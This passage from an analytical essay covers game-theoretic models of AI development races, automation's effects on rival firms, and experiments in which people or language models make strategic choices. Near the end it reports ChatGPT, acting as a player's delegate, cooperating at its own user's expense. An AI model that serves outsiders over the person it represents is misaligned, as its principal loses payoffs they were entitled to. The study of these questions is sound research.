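If a race takes a million rounds instead of a hundred, the prize hardly matters, and payoffs depend mostly on what players earn each round. In the researchers' main example, each round's market is worth 4, players share it in proportion to their speed, and safe play costs 1. Two safe players earn 1 each, while a safe player facing an unsafe one earns 0.6. An unsafe player earns 2.4(1 − p) against a safe one and 2(1 − p) against another unsafe one. Without monitoring, two safe players earn more than two unsafe ones when p is above 0.5. Above 0.7, safe play is dominant, so the long race becomes a harmony game, which the short race is not at almost any level of risk.

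Retaliation also starts to work when the race is long. The model includes a conditional player, who plays safe in the first round and then copies the rival's last move. In a short race, this fails against an unsafe rival, who gets ahead in the first round, stays ahead and takes the prize. In a long race, the unsafe rival earns 2.4 in the first round but only 2 in each later round. Conditional players can drive out unsafe ones at any risk above 0.25.

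That is lower than the 0.5 at which safety becomes better for everyone, so the dilemma is reversed. At a risk of 0.4, players who are all unsafe would earn 1.2 each, but the population settles on safe play and earns 1 each. Han and colleagues conclude that here a regulator should encourage risk-taking. Monitoring can cause the same problem by making players too cautious when the risk is low.

I would not lean heavily on the unmonitored version of this result.

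It depends on the conditional player avoiding the setback even after copying an unsafe rival for almost the whole race. If copying carried the same risk, conditional players would take over only above 0.5, the same threshold above which safety is better for everyone.

Most competition between law firms looks more like the long race, since firms gain and lose clients every year and their survival doesn't depend on any single contract. Competing to be first to sell a new AI legal service might be a short race.

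### Regulating the wrong zone

In the short race, a rule that forces everyone to be safe raises each player's payoff from 0.6 to 1 if the risk is 60%, but lowers it from 1.35 to 1 if the risk is 10%. At 90%, the rule changes nothing because the population is already safe. Han and colleagues therefore say that regulation outside the middle zone does nothing or reduces welfare.

When the risk is 90%, a rule has no effect only if the players already choose safety. If two firms were both stuck rushing, a rule would raise the payoff from 0.15 to 1, and they would stay safe even after it lapsed. The researchers allow for something like this when they say that incentives could help players who are slow to learn.

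In the model, "welfare" means the players' average payoff. In the innovation zone, at a risk of 10%, haste gains each player 0.35. If each setback also harmed outsiders by more than 3.5 in the same units, the expected harm would exceed the gain, and the rule would be worth having.

A regulator also has to know which zone a race is in, which means estimating p and s before anyone has much experience of the technology. Two follow-up papers look for remedies that need less information. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2021) let safe players slow down an unsafe rival, for instance by reporting it or refusing to share knowledge, though doing so also slows the safe player. If both players stop completely, the unsafe player gains almost nothing by exploiting a safe one. T is then about zero, only R and P matter,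 and safety spreads throughout the middle zone. But when punishment slows the rival a lot and the punisher only a little, it also suppresses haste in the innovation zone, where haste is useful. Rewarding safe players with extra speed avoids this in several of the cases they studied.

The other remedy is a voluntary pledge. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a pledge to be safe. Like the contract between the two AI office managers, it binds only if both players agree to it, and only those who break it face punishment. A player who has pledged plays unsafe against anyone who refuses. Refusing therefore earns P and mutual pledging earns R, so pledges spread when R is greater than P, as long as making one reduces a player's payoff only slightly. In the simulations, players mostly declined to pledge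 when the risk was low and kept their pledges when it was in the lower part of the middle zone, without any regulator estimating the risk. Where punishment was weak, some players pledged and then played unsafe anyway.

In practice, regulators also have to choose whom a rule binds. *Artificial intelligence development races in heterogeneous settings* simulates developers with very unequal numbers of connections, and finds that enforcing safety on a few of the best connected eases the race in nearly all cases. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2026), in *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation*, model a company that builds a general AI system and another company that adapts it for a particular use. A badly designed minimum standard can lower overall safety, because the first company does less and relies on what the law requires of the second. For example, if a court required law firms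 to check every AI draft, the AI's developer might put less effort into preventing false citations.

### People in the race

All of this assumes that players respond to payoffs. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a version of the race online for money. Of the 471 people they recruited, 340 finished, and their main regression covers 338.

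Participants played in pairs, with each person acting as a company. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step, and an unsafe choice moved them 1.5. Each round also paid both players 1 if both were safe and 2 if both were unsafe. If their choices differed, the unsafe player got 2.4 and the safe player got 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 (worth £2), and tied players won 50 each.

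The winner then faced a risk of losing everything earned in the race. The risk grew with the share of rounds in which the winner had been unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Players could see their own risk on screen throughout.

In a single round, T = 2.4, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0.6. This is a deadlock, but the risk at the end of the race changes the game. Over an average race of nine rounds, two players who are always safe expect 59 each, while two who are always unsafe expect 68 × (1 − maximum risk) each. Mutual safety is better once the maximum risk exceeds about 13%. The table compares always-safe players with always-unsafe ones, and its last column shows what participants did from the second round on.

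| Maximum risk | T | R | P | S | Game | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109.4 | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Deadlock | 64% |
| 60% | 48.6 | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Stag hunt | 56% |
| 90% | 12.2 | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Stag hunt | 56% |

None of the three groups faced a prisoner's dilemma by this calculation, but players could also mix safe and unsafe moves. Even with a maximum risk of 90%, a player who was unsafe in only one of nine rounds against an always-safe rival would win by half a step and run a 10% risk, for an expected payoff of 99. The researchers then added two strategies that copy the rival's last move, one starting safe and the other unsafe. At maximum risks of 10% and 60%, both players were unsafe in every equilibrium. At 60% this is a dilemma, because each player's expected payoff is 27, compared with 59 if both are safe. At 90%, the only equilibrium was to start safe and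 then copy the rival.

Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and that their general attitude to risk, measured with a choice of gambles, would predict how they played. Neither prediction held up. The 10% group, which the researchers added later, played somewhat less safely than the others in a simple comparison, but the difference was not statistically significant in the main regression.

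This counts against the sceptic's assumption that delegators take their own expected losses into account. Here the chooser bore the whole loss and saw the risk on the screen, yet raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no visible difference. But people played the race only once, for a couple of pounds, and a law firm that had lost a few contracts might learn to take the risk into account.

The clearest other pattern was that players followed their rivals. The odds that a player would be unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had been unsafe in the previous round. Players who started unsafe also tended to be unsafe later, though this pattern was weaker.

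The evidence on falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is weaker. When both players had just been safe, the one behind was more likely to turn unsafe, but this effect was barely statistically significant, and only in the regression that included first-round choices. When a player had just been unsafe, the estimated effect was reversed, and players who were ahead were slightly more likely to stay unsafe. The rules also gave trailing players a reason to gamble that was unrelated to fear, because only winners could suffer a setback. In contrast, a real firm that is behind and stops checking its AI still bears the loss when the AI fails.

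Fernández Domingos and Han point out that these patterns came from exploratory analysis and don't establish causes. Every participant had a rival, so we can't tell from the experiment how much competition added to unsafe play. A comparison group playing alone against the clock would have helped to measure that.

### Language models in the race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (*Humans Are More Diverse*, August 2026) ran the same race with seven language models, each playing against a copy of itself. They first re-ran the human regression and got almost identical numbers. Over the first five rounds, people were unsafe 56% of the time. GPT-5-nano was unsafe 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%, while the three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

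The models also responded to risk very differently. GPT-5-nano was mostly safe at every level. Gemini 3 Flash was always unsafe at a maximum risk of 10%, and still unsafe 54% of the time at 90%. Claude Opus 5 was unsafe almost every time at 10% and almost never at 90%, and judging by its overall rate, it was nearly always safe at 60% too. That is close to the best result for the pair at all three levels, even at 60%, where mutual haste is the equilibrium but mutual safety would leave both better off. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes that capable AIs will escape dilemmas, but a copy of oneself is an unusually easy rival to cooperate with, and two law firms may well buy different AIs.

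It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers tested comprehension in detail on another, much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. In one test, changing the story around the game shifted the model's choices by up to 34 percentage points when the letter P stood for the safe action, but had no effect when Q did.

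Unsafe play didn't rise steadily as races grew from three to five players, though the theory might suggest it would. GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time with three, four and five players, and GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84% and 87%. Adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the prompt, so this is a weak test.

Instructions had a much larger effect. Pham and colleagues told models that their company's executive had one of six attitudes to risk, from very cautious to very bold. In the models tested this way, going from the most cautious to the boldest raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. People's measured attitude to risk was almost uncorrelated with their unsafe play. A firm that lets an AI decide how fast to race may therefore get roughly the attitude to risk that it writes into the prompt, and a firm that fears its rival has a reason to write in a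 bold one.

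## Does one firm's delegation make its rivals worse off or better off?

In the race for the bank's contract, one law firm's gain was the other's loss, and the model left out the bank's interests. In ordinary competition, customers matter too, because they often gain what the losing firm gives up.

Suppose two law firms each draft 100 wills a year. Each will costs $800 to produce, mostly in staff time, and the fee is $1,000, so each firm makes a $20,000 profit. Firm A then hands the drafting to an AI, which lowers its cost to $500 per will, including the cost of mistakes. Firm A cuts its fee to $850, and Firm B has to match it to keep its clients.

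A's delegation has reduced B's earnings by $15,000, to $5,000, but B's clients pay $15,000 less, which offsets that loss. A earns $15,000 more, and its own clients also save $15,000. In total, the two firms and their clients are $30,000 better off, which is exactly what A saves on producing 100 wills.

If B delegates too, the fee might fall to $600, leaving each firm with $10,000. In thousands of dollars, T is 35, R is 20, P is 10 and S is 5, so the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma. But their clients save $80,000 a year, while the two firms together lose only $20,000.

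Economists call an effect like B's loss a pecuniary externality, because it works only through prices. It is usually no reason to interfere, but there are exceptions. Price changes can make an economy less efficient when people can't insure themselves or borrow freely, as Bayraktar (2026) points out in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*. The sum above also leaves out A's staff. If A saves the $300 per will by no longer paying a paralegal, and the paralegal finds no other work, much of A's gain is the paralegal's loss.

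### AI that predicts demand

Economists normally expect a cost-saving technology to hurt the firms that don't adopt it. *AI Adoption in a Competitive Market* (Gans, 2022) shows that AI need not hurt those firms if it is used to predict demand.

The firms in this model could be bakeries selling identical fresh bread, each too small to affect the price. A bakery has to hire its staff before it knows how many customers will come, so without AI it bakes the same amount every day. With AI it knows in advance whether a day will be busy, so it bakes more on busy days and less on quiet ones.

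In Gans's example, the price is 1 − Q on a quiet day and 2 − Q on a busy day, where Q is the total amount baked. Baking an amount q costs q² in wages, so a bakery does best by baking an amount equal to half the price it expects. If both kinds of day are equally likely, every bakery bakes 0.5 without AI. The price is then 0.5 on quiet days and 1.5 on busy ones, which averages 1. Each bakery's average revenue is 0.5 and its wages are 0.25, leaving an average profit of 0.25.

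The first bakery to adopt AI bakes 0.25 on quiet days and 0.75 on busy ones. It bakes no more bread on average, but it sells more of it at the high price, so its profit rises to 0.3125. As other bakeries adopt AI, they also bake more when the price is high and less when it is low. The price then varies less, so there is less to gain from predicting it. The last column below shows what the bread is worth to customers beyond what they pay for it.

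| Bakeries with AI | Quiet-day price | Busy-day price | Profit without AI | Profit with AI | Gain from adopting | Customers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.25 | 0.313 | 0.063 | 0.125 |
| Half | 0.60 | 1.40 | 0.25 | 0.290 | 0.040 | 0.130 |
| All | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.25 | 0.278 | 0.028 | 0.139 |

A bakery without AI earns 0.25 no matter how many rivals adopt AI, because the average price never changes. The bakery is therefore under no pressure to follow them, and it has less reason to adopt AI as more of them do.

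Adopters do reduce each other's profits. Suppose the AI costs 0.04 a day. Bakeries then adopt until half of them have it, when the gain just covers the cost. Every bakery nets 0.25, the same as without the AI. The bakeries' combined profit would be highest if only about 23% of them adopted. But customers are better off when half adopt, and in this example each extra adopter benefits customers by exactly as much as it reduces the other adopters' profits, so half is the best share for bakeries and customers together.

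### When non-adopters lose, and when they gain

These results depend on α, the output elasticity of labour. If a firm uses 1% more labour, its output rises by α%. In the bakery example, α = 1/2.

An adopter's output is proportional to the price raised to the power α/(1 − α). In the earlier example, the price is 0.5 on quiet days and 1.5 on busy ones. One unit here is what the firm would produce at a price of 1. If α is 2/3, the power is 2, so the firm produces 0.25 units on quiet days and 2.25 on busy ones, or 1.25 on average. Adopters then produce more than before, so the average price falls and firms without AI lose. If α is 1/3, the power is 1/2, so the firm produces about 0.71 units on quiet days and 1.22 on busy ones, or 0.97 on average. Adopters then produce slightly less than before, so the average price rises and firms without AI gain.

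In this model, α is also labour's share of costs. Law firms spend most of their money on people, so one that used AI to predict its workload would probably hurt its rivals. A business that spends mostly on buildings and machines might help its rivals by doing the same.

Gans concludes that when α is below 1/2, too few firms adopt to maximise the firms' combined profit, because adopters ignore the benefit to everyone else. This seems too strong when α is only just below 1/2, because the benefit to non-adopters is then tiny, while adopters still reduce each other's gains, as the bakeries did. And since these firms affect other people only through prices, any extra profit from adopting a little more would come from their customers.

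Gans also describes a benefit that makes no one worse off. Firms that use AI to foresee a busy period hire more people, which pushes up wages. A firm without AI can guess from the higher wages that demand is about to rise, so it gets part of the forecast for free and has less reason to pay for its own AI.

In the long run, investors put money into the industry until expected profits are zero, whether or not firms use AI. Gans shows that average prices end up no higher with AI than without it, so customers eventually get the benefit.

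All this applies to AI that a firm uses to choose how much to produce. When AI does the work itself, as with the wills, its effect on rivals depends much more on what happens to the people who used to do that work.

### When workers are also customers

In March 2026 Falk and Tsoukalas published a model in which replacing workers with AI can leave every firm's owners worse off. As Banerjee and Wang explain in *The Reverse Big Push* (2026), each firm keeps all the savings on its own labour but takes into account only a small share of the lost demand.

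The model has N identical firms, which share all the spending in their sector equally. A worker earns w for a task and an AI does it for c, so automating the task saves s = w − c. The replaced worker recovers a fraction η of the lost income, through a new job or benefits. Workers spend a fraction λ of their income in the sector. Each automated task therefore reduces spending there by

ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

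Suppose the wage is 1, replaced workers recover 30% of their income, and workers spend half their income in the sector. A replaced worker's spending in the sector falls from 0.5 to 0.15, so ℓ is 0.35. With ten firms (N = 10), each loses 0.035 in sales. The firm that replaced the worker keeps all of s but loses only its own 0.035, so it automates whenever s is greater than ℓ/N. Owners as a group gain only if s is greater than ℓ. Rivals bear the difference, ℓ(1 − 1/N), which is the rival loss r in the earlier four-number test.

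The same model can produce very different games, depending on the cost of AI and what happens to replaced workers. The table assumes ten firms, a wage of 1, and no cost of switching to AI.

| AI cost c | Income recovered η | Saving s | Lost demand ℓ | Firm's own gain per task, s − ℓ/N | Each owner's gain per task if all automate, s − ℓ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 30% | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.665 | 0.35 | All automate and all owners gain |
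| 0.80 | 30% | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.165 | −0.15 | All automate and all owners lose |
| 0.98 | 30% | 0.02 | 0.35 | −0.015 | −0.33 | Nobody automates, which suits owners best |
| 1.05 | 120% | −0.05 | −0.10 | −0.04 | 0.05 | Nobody automates, though all owners would gain |

Owners are in a deadlock game when AI costs 0.3 and in a prisoner's dilemma when it costs 0.8. Cheap AI is safer for owners than AI that is only slightly cheaper than people, because a large saving outweighs the lost sales.

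In the last row, replaced workers move to jobs that pay 20% more, so automation increases spending. A firm gets back only a tenth of the increase, which isn't enough to cover the extra cost of the AI. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which firms delegate too little. Falk and Tsoukalas think this case is much less likely than the opposite one, because workers who lost their jobs have usually suffered large and lasting falls in earnings.

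More competition makes the dilemma worse. A monopolist facing an AI cost of 0.8 would not automate, because it would bear the whole loss of 0.35 to save 0.2. With two firms, each bears only half the loss from its own automation, or 0.175, which is less than the 0.2 it saves, so both automate.

As in any prisoner's dilemma, promises to hold back on automation wouldn't be enough. A universal basic income wouldn't change the decision either, because it adds the same amount to spending whether or not a firm automates. A tax on profits reduces the gain from automating but never turns it into a loss. Falk and Tsoukalas recommend a tax on each automated task, equal to the loss the firm imposes on its rivals. With ten firms, this tax is 0.315, which would turn the gain of 0.165 in the second row into a loss of 0.15.

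### When some tasks are harder to automate

Real firms automate the easy tasks first. Falk and Tsoukalas model this by adding a cost of fitting AI into the business, where automating one more task costs k times the share of tasks the firm has already automated.

If AI costs 0.3 and k is 1, a firm with very many rivals automates until the cost of integrating the next task reaches its saving of 0.7, so it automates 70% of its tasks. If the owners decided together, they would stop at 35%, where the cost of integrating the next task equals s − ℓ. At 35%, their profit per task, averaged over all tasks, is about 0.06 higher than with no automation. At 70%, it is no higher than with no automation, because the firms save 0.49 per task on wages but lose 0.245 in sales and spend 0.245 on integration.

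If integration gets easier and k falls to 0.3, automating the last task costs 0.3, less than both each firm's saving of 0.7 and the owners' joint gain of 0.35. Each firm and the owners as a group then want to automate everything, so the gap disappears.

However, the gap first widens, from 35 percentage points to 50 as k falls from 1 to 0.7, because individual firms reach 100% while the joint optimum is still 50%. It then narrows, reaching zero at k = 0.35. An industry could therefore automate far more than is good for its owners during a transition, and this excess could disappear as the technology gets easier to use.

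Falk and Tsoukalas emphasise that better AI widens the gap, but they mean a different kind of improvement, in which an AI produces more per task than a person. A firm that automates faster than its rivals then also takes a larger share of the sector's spending. Every firm tries to gain share this way, but none succeeds because they all expand equally.

### Counting workers and buyers

When AI costs 0.3 and there is no integration cost, owners gain 0.35 from each automated task, but the replaced worker loses 0.7. Falk and Tsoukalas consider a planner who values workers' income as well as profit. A planner who valued the two equally would ban automation entirely. Even if a dollar lost by a worker counted half as much as a dollar gained by an owner, automation would only break even.

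This verdict leaves out the buyers. Firms in the basic model produce just as much with AI as with people, and they sell all of it. When spending falls by 0.35, prices must therefore fall until buyers get the same goods for 0.35 less. As with the wills, the firms' lost revenue is somebody else's saving. Adding the buyers gives these totals for each automated task:

| Who | AI costs 0.3 | AI costs 0.8 |
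|---|---|---|
| Owners | +0.35 | −0.15 |
| Replaced worker | −0.70 | −0.70 |
| Buyers, through lower prices | +0.35 | +0.35 |
| Total | 0 | −0.50 |

Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that their money measure understates the benefit to consumers when AI raises output. But in their model buyers gain from lower prices even when output stays the same.

The lost demand ℓ drops out of the total, which always equals ηw − c. If replaced workers recover their income through new work, ηw is the value of that work and c is the cost of the AI that freed them to do it. At an AI cost of 0.3, society gets 0.3 of new work and spends 0.3 on AI. So ℓ determines whether the owners are in a dilemma, but the gain or loss to society depends on whether replaced workers find something worthwhile to do. (If part of the AI's price is the supplier's profit, that profit belongs in the total as well.)

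This calculation relies on prices falling far enough for firms to sell everything they produce. If prices fall slowly, firms may cut production and lay off more people, and then the lost demand is a real loss to society.

### Does anything replace the lost spending?

In the basic model, when replaced workers spend less, nobody else spends more to make up for it. A month before Falk and Tsoukalas published, economists attacked a similar assumption in a scenario from Citrini Research, an investment research firm. In that scenario, AI layoffs cause a spiral of falling demand and an economic crisis by 2028. Economic Forces' *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* (2026) replied that workers' lost income goes to the owners of capital, who spend it or save it, and that their savings fund investment. Falling prices also let people buy more, which creates work elsewhere.

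This is a good objection to the idea of an endless spiral. But Economic Forces relies heavily on the fact that every dollar of output is by definition a dollar of income for someone. That is also true in a recession, when output and income fall together, so it can't show that spending won't fall.

Falk and Tsoukalas extend their model so that owners spend some of their profits in the sector. The harm to rivals disappears if owners spend at least ℓ/s of what they save by automating, where ℓ is the demand lost per automated task and s is the saving. If AI costs 0.3 of the wage, owners must spend half of their savings. If it costs 0.8, they would have to spend 175%, which is impossible, so their spending can't remove the prisoner's dilemma in that case.

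However, this counts only the firms' own profits. The firms also pay AI's supplier 0.8 for every automated task. If the supplier, its staff and its investors spent 44% of that in the sector, compared with the 50% the worker used to spend, they would replace the missing 0.35. The dilemma therefore depends on most of the money paid for AI being spent outside the sector, which is realistic for a small town far from any AI company but less so for the United States as a whole.

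Competitors in a single narrow industry are also unlikely to face this dilemma. Paralegals spend far less than half their wages on lawyers. If they spend 1%, ℓ falls to 0.007, and owners of law firms gain from any AI that saves more than 0.7% of the wage. The paralegals' lost spending mostly hurts shops and landlords, who don't compete with law firms. Falk and Tsoukalas say that a one-sector model understates the problem for this reason. That may be right for the economy as a whole, but when workers spend most of their wages outside the industry, the problem is smaller among direct rivals. The N firms in the model are better understood as all the businesses in a town or country.

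A central bank may be able to replace the lost spending across a whole country. Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, build a model in which automation shifts income from workers, who spend all their income, to the richest 10%, who save more. As in Falk and Tsoukalas's model, each firm automates to raise its profits and ignores the effect on other firms' sales.

In their numerical example, automation raises capital's share of income from 40% to 43% and increases what the economy could produce by 10%. If the central bank keeps the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) unchanged, demand is too weak and output ends up about 7% lower. If it sets interest rates to maintain full employment, output ends up 10% higher. Workers' share of income falls from 60% to 57% in both cases. Their income ends up about 12% lower in the first case and, after an initial drop, about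 4.5% higher in the second.

So the same decisions by the same firms can end well or badly depending on the central bank. The newsletter Unpopular Front likens the trap to John Maynard Keynes's worry that cutting wages may look like a gain to each business but not work when they all do it.

Fornaro and Wolf don't expect the central bank to find this easy. Automation reduces the demand for labour, so real wages have to fall at first to keep everyone employed. Employers rarely cut wages in money terms, so the central bank must let prices rise somewhat instead. Later, weak spending by workers may require an interest rate below zero, which the bank can't set in their model. They suggest subsidising employment or cutting taxes on labour, which would lower firms' costs and support workers' incomes. They also stress that a slump is only one possibility. A national central bank also can't do much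 for one town whose income is flowing elsewhere.

Even if demand never falls short, automation can reduce what people consume. Bayraktar models an economy in which prices adjust freely and everything sells. Consumption falls in a pessimistic scenario where AI makes it harder for low-skilled workers to move up, makes existing equipment obsolete, and enriches a narrow group of owners. It rises in another scenario with larger productivity gains, less obsolescence and broader ownership. Rough US data put the current economy near the boundary between the two. The pessimistic scenario is a stress test, and Bayraktar chose some of its most important numbers, such as how AI affects reskilling, rather than estimating them. The model isn't designed to test whether firms automate more than they should, but it does show that ownership and retraining can matter as much as competition.

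### The same town, four games

Banerjee and Wang keep the link between wages and local spending but change the choice firms face. Every firm in their model can use AI either to help a full team of people or to replace some or all of them. A team costs the same whether business is good or bad, but it earns more from each additional customer because people can customise the work, check it and answer for it. A firm therefore gains most from keeping its team when the local market is large, and the market is larger when other firms keep theirs.

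In an invented town, a full team's payroll is 1 and workers spend half their wages locally. Other customers spend 2 per firm. The market is therefore worth 2.5 per firm if every firm keeps its team, and 2 if no firm does. A firm with a team earns 75% of its market, less the payroll. A firm that replaces the whole team has no payroll but earns a smaller percentage, which depends on how good the AI is. In the table, keeping the team counts as holding back.

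| Percentage an automated firm earns | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.500 | 0.875 | 0.400 | 0.500 | Harmony, with teams |
| 30% | 0.750 | 0.875 | 0.600 | 0.500 | Stag hunt |
| 40% | 1.000 | 0.875 | 0.800 | 0.500 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 45% | 1.125 | 0.875 | 0.900 | 0.500 | Deadlock |

At 30%, a firm does better with a team if at least 44% of the others keep theirs, and better without one otherwise. Banerjee and Wang show that the same starting point can then lead the town's firms either to keep their teams or to automate. If firms can reorganise only occasionally, they may automate because they expect others to do so before their next chance to change, and their automating makes those expectations correct.

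Layoffs at other firms lower wages, which makes a team cheaper but leaves the remaining workers with less to spend. Banerjee and Wang find that falling wages don't remove either outcome if the drop in spending matters more to a firm than the cheaper team.

At 40%, a tax or subsidy to protect the teams would have to be permanent. At 30%, temporary support for firms that keep their teams could be enough, but it may have to continue well past the 44% mark because firms that still expect others to automate could restart the slide toward automation.

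The stag hunt exists only if a firm earns more from each extra customer with people than with AI. Banerjee and Wang accept that this isn't true of every service, and that AI will sometimes serve a growing market better. When they say that keeping teams is best in the stag hunt, they also mean best for the town. The AI supplier and the firms' owners spend their extra income elsewhere, and the model leaves out the businesses that receive it.

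## What has happened when competitors did delegate to machines?

Most of the payoffs so far come from models or invented examples. Researchers have also paid people to play games with AI systems and studied firms that let software set their prices. The results are mixed, and *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* still lists as an open question whether delegating to AI makes people more or less cooperative and honest.

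Few of these studies measure both the pressure to delegate and what everyone would have earned if nobody had.

### Bargaining with help from an AI

Zhu et al. had 243 people trade coloured chips online in 81 groups of three. Each colour was worth a different amount to each player, so a swap could leave both traders better off, but nobody knew what the chips were worth to the others. Players took turns proposing a swap, such as seven red chips for three green ones, which either of the others could accept.

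Each group played three games, each with a different kind of help from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. As an adviser, the AI suggested a move. As a coach, it commented on the move a player had in mind. As a delegate, it made the move itself, and the player couldn't stop it. On any turn, a player could use the help or not, and the other two players couldn't see which.

A group's score was the share of the possible gains from trade that it achieved. In an earlier experiment, 72 groups with no AI averaged 0.537, or 0.179 per person. Groups with access to the delegate scored 0.084 higher, while the adviser and the coach made almost no difference. The p-value for the delegate's effect is 0.033 (the probability of a difference at least this large if the delegate had no effect), or 0.10 after correcting for testing three kinds of help.

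In the delegate games, people who made all their own proposals did slightly better than those who let the AI make at least one (0.218 against 0.201). Zhu et al. think the AI improved the offers available to everyone, because it proposed larger swaps with more to gain, while people tend to propose small, even ones. They conclude that people delegate too little, and call this a "social dilemma of adoption".

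This conclusion needs more support. The non-delegators' lead over the earlier groups has a p-value of 0.054, or 0.16 after correction. Players also chose whether to delegate, so, as Zhu et al. warn, the better bargainers may have preferred to play by hand. In the adviser games, players accepted 158 trades that the AI had helped to propose, almost as many as the 160 in the delegate games, and those trades were worth about as much. Yet players in the adviser games who ignored the AI did no better than people in the earlier groups, which makes it more plausible that the non-delegators were simply better bargainers.

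It is also unclear whether more delegation would have helped. Groups in the delegate games, where the AI made roughly half the proposals, scored about 0.62. Groups that Zhu et al. simulated with the AI making every move scored 0.595. The difference is within the margin of error, but it is no evidence that a group would gain by delegating everything.

Bargaining differs from most competition between firms because no trade happens unless both sides agree. A law firm, for example, can lose a client to a rival's AI without agreeing to anything.

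### Delegation as a promise

An older line of experiments tests whether people cooperate more when a machine plays for them. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022) gave each member of a six-person group 40 units of money. In each of ten rounds, a player could put 0, 2 or 4 units into a common pot. If the pot reached 120, everyone kept what they had left. If it fell short, there was a 90% chance that they all lost it.

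A fair share is 20 units. If all six players pay it, each keeps 20. If nobody pays, each expects to keep 4. A player who pays nothing while the other five pay their share also expects to keep 4, because the pot falls short. A player who is the only one to pay the 20 expects to keep 2. The choice between paying a fair share and paying nothing is therefore a stag hunt.

When people played for themselves, 8 of 12 groups reached the target. When each person instead picked one of five simple programs to play for them, 13 of 15 groups reached it. When people set their program's rules themselves, 7 of 8 groups did. Only about 8% of the people who set their own rules made a program that never paid.

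Players had to choose their program before seeing anyone else's moves, and couldn't change it during the game. Fernández Domingos and colleagues think the program therefore worked as a commitment. A player who had decided to pay couldn't later give in to temptation, or stop paying out of anger at a free rider.

The samples are small, however. Across both kinds of delegation, 20 of 23 groups succeeded, compared with 8 of 12 without delegation. A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in five. Groups that mixed three people with three programs succeeded 11 times out of 16, hardly better than people alone.

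In the first game of a larger follow-up, groups that delegated reached the target much less often than groups that played for themselves. *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025) tested 115 groups of four, with a target of 80 and a 50% chance of loss if a group missed it. In that game, 42 of 71 delegating groups reached the target, compared with 37 of the 44 other groups.

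The delegators weren't more selfish, since their programs paid something in more rounds than people did. But the programs couldn't adjust their payments as the game went on, so some groups paid far too much and others narrowly missed the target. A near miss leaves players worse off than if they had each paid 20 or paid nothing. Four players who each pay 20 reach the target and keep 20. Four who pay nothing have an even chance of keeping all 40, so they also expect to keep 20. If the group stops at a total of 76, with each player having paid 19, each expects to keep only 10.5.

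The gap was largest when players could pay any whole number from 0 to 4. In that version, 91% of the groups that played for themselves succeeded, compared with only about half of the groups that delegated. When players could pay only 0, 2 or 4, the success rates didn't differ significantly.

Delegators responded better to failure. Terrucha and colleagues gave the groups an unannounced second game and let delegators reprogram their machines. Delegators whose group had failed raised their payments. Among groups without machines, those that had failed tended to pay less than those that had succeeded. People may be slower to feel betrayed by a program, or may plan more calmly when they make all their decisions in advance.

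In both experiments, the researchers decided who would delegate, so the results show what happens when a whole group delegates, but not whether any one member would want to. Players were also committed only because they could not change their programs, so a law firm that can rewrite its AI's instructions overnight is barely committed.

### Facing somebody else's ChatGPT

An AI can also change how other people treat its user. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) had 2,905 people play five two-player games for money. ChatGPT could decide for one player in each pair. In some versions chance determined whether it did, and in others the player chose.

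People who knew that they were facing ChatGPT treated the other player worse, even though a real person would receive that player's winnings.

| Choice | Facing a person's decision | Facing ChatGPT's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperate in a stag hunt | 76% | 70% |
| Trust the other player with money | 74% | 62% |
| Pick the most popular option when both players gain by matching | 69% | 60% |
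| Average offer when splitting 10 units | 4.81 | 4.53 |

An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024), put the resulting loss in average payoffs at 6%. That figure covers only the change in people's own choices, not ChatGPT's choices, which were often more generous than a person's. ChatGPT always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt.

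In the published version, which counts both, ChatGPT's involvement raises average payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, and raises them for both sides when players split a sum of money. It lowers average payoffs in the matching game because ChatGPT rarely picked the popular option.

The averages hide who gained. In the experiment's prisoner's dilemma T was 8, R was 5, P was 3 and S was 1. In its stag hunt R was 8, T was 5, P was 4 and S was 1. The cooperation rates in the first table then imply roughly these expected payoffs:

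| Game | Each of two people without AI | Player represented by ChatGPT | The other player | Average with ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 4.4 | 3.0 | 6.5 | 4.7 |
| Stag hunt | 5.9 | 5.9 | 7.1 | 6.5 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, ChatGPT raised the pair's combined payoff at its own user's expense. A player who wanted as much money as possible would have done much better by defecting in person, which earns about 5.8 on average against people who cooperate 56% of the time. For such a player, ChatGPT wasn't aligned AI in the sense used here and behaved more like the less loyal office manager, which maximises both firms' combined profit.

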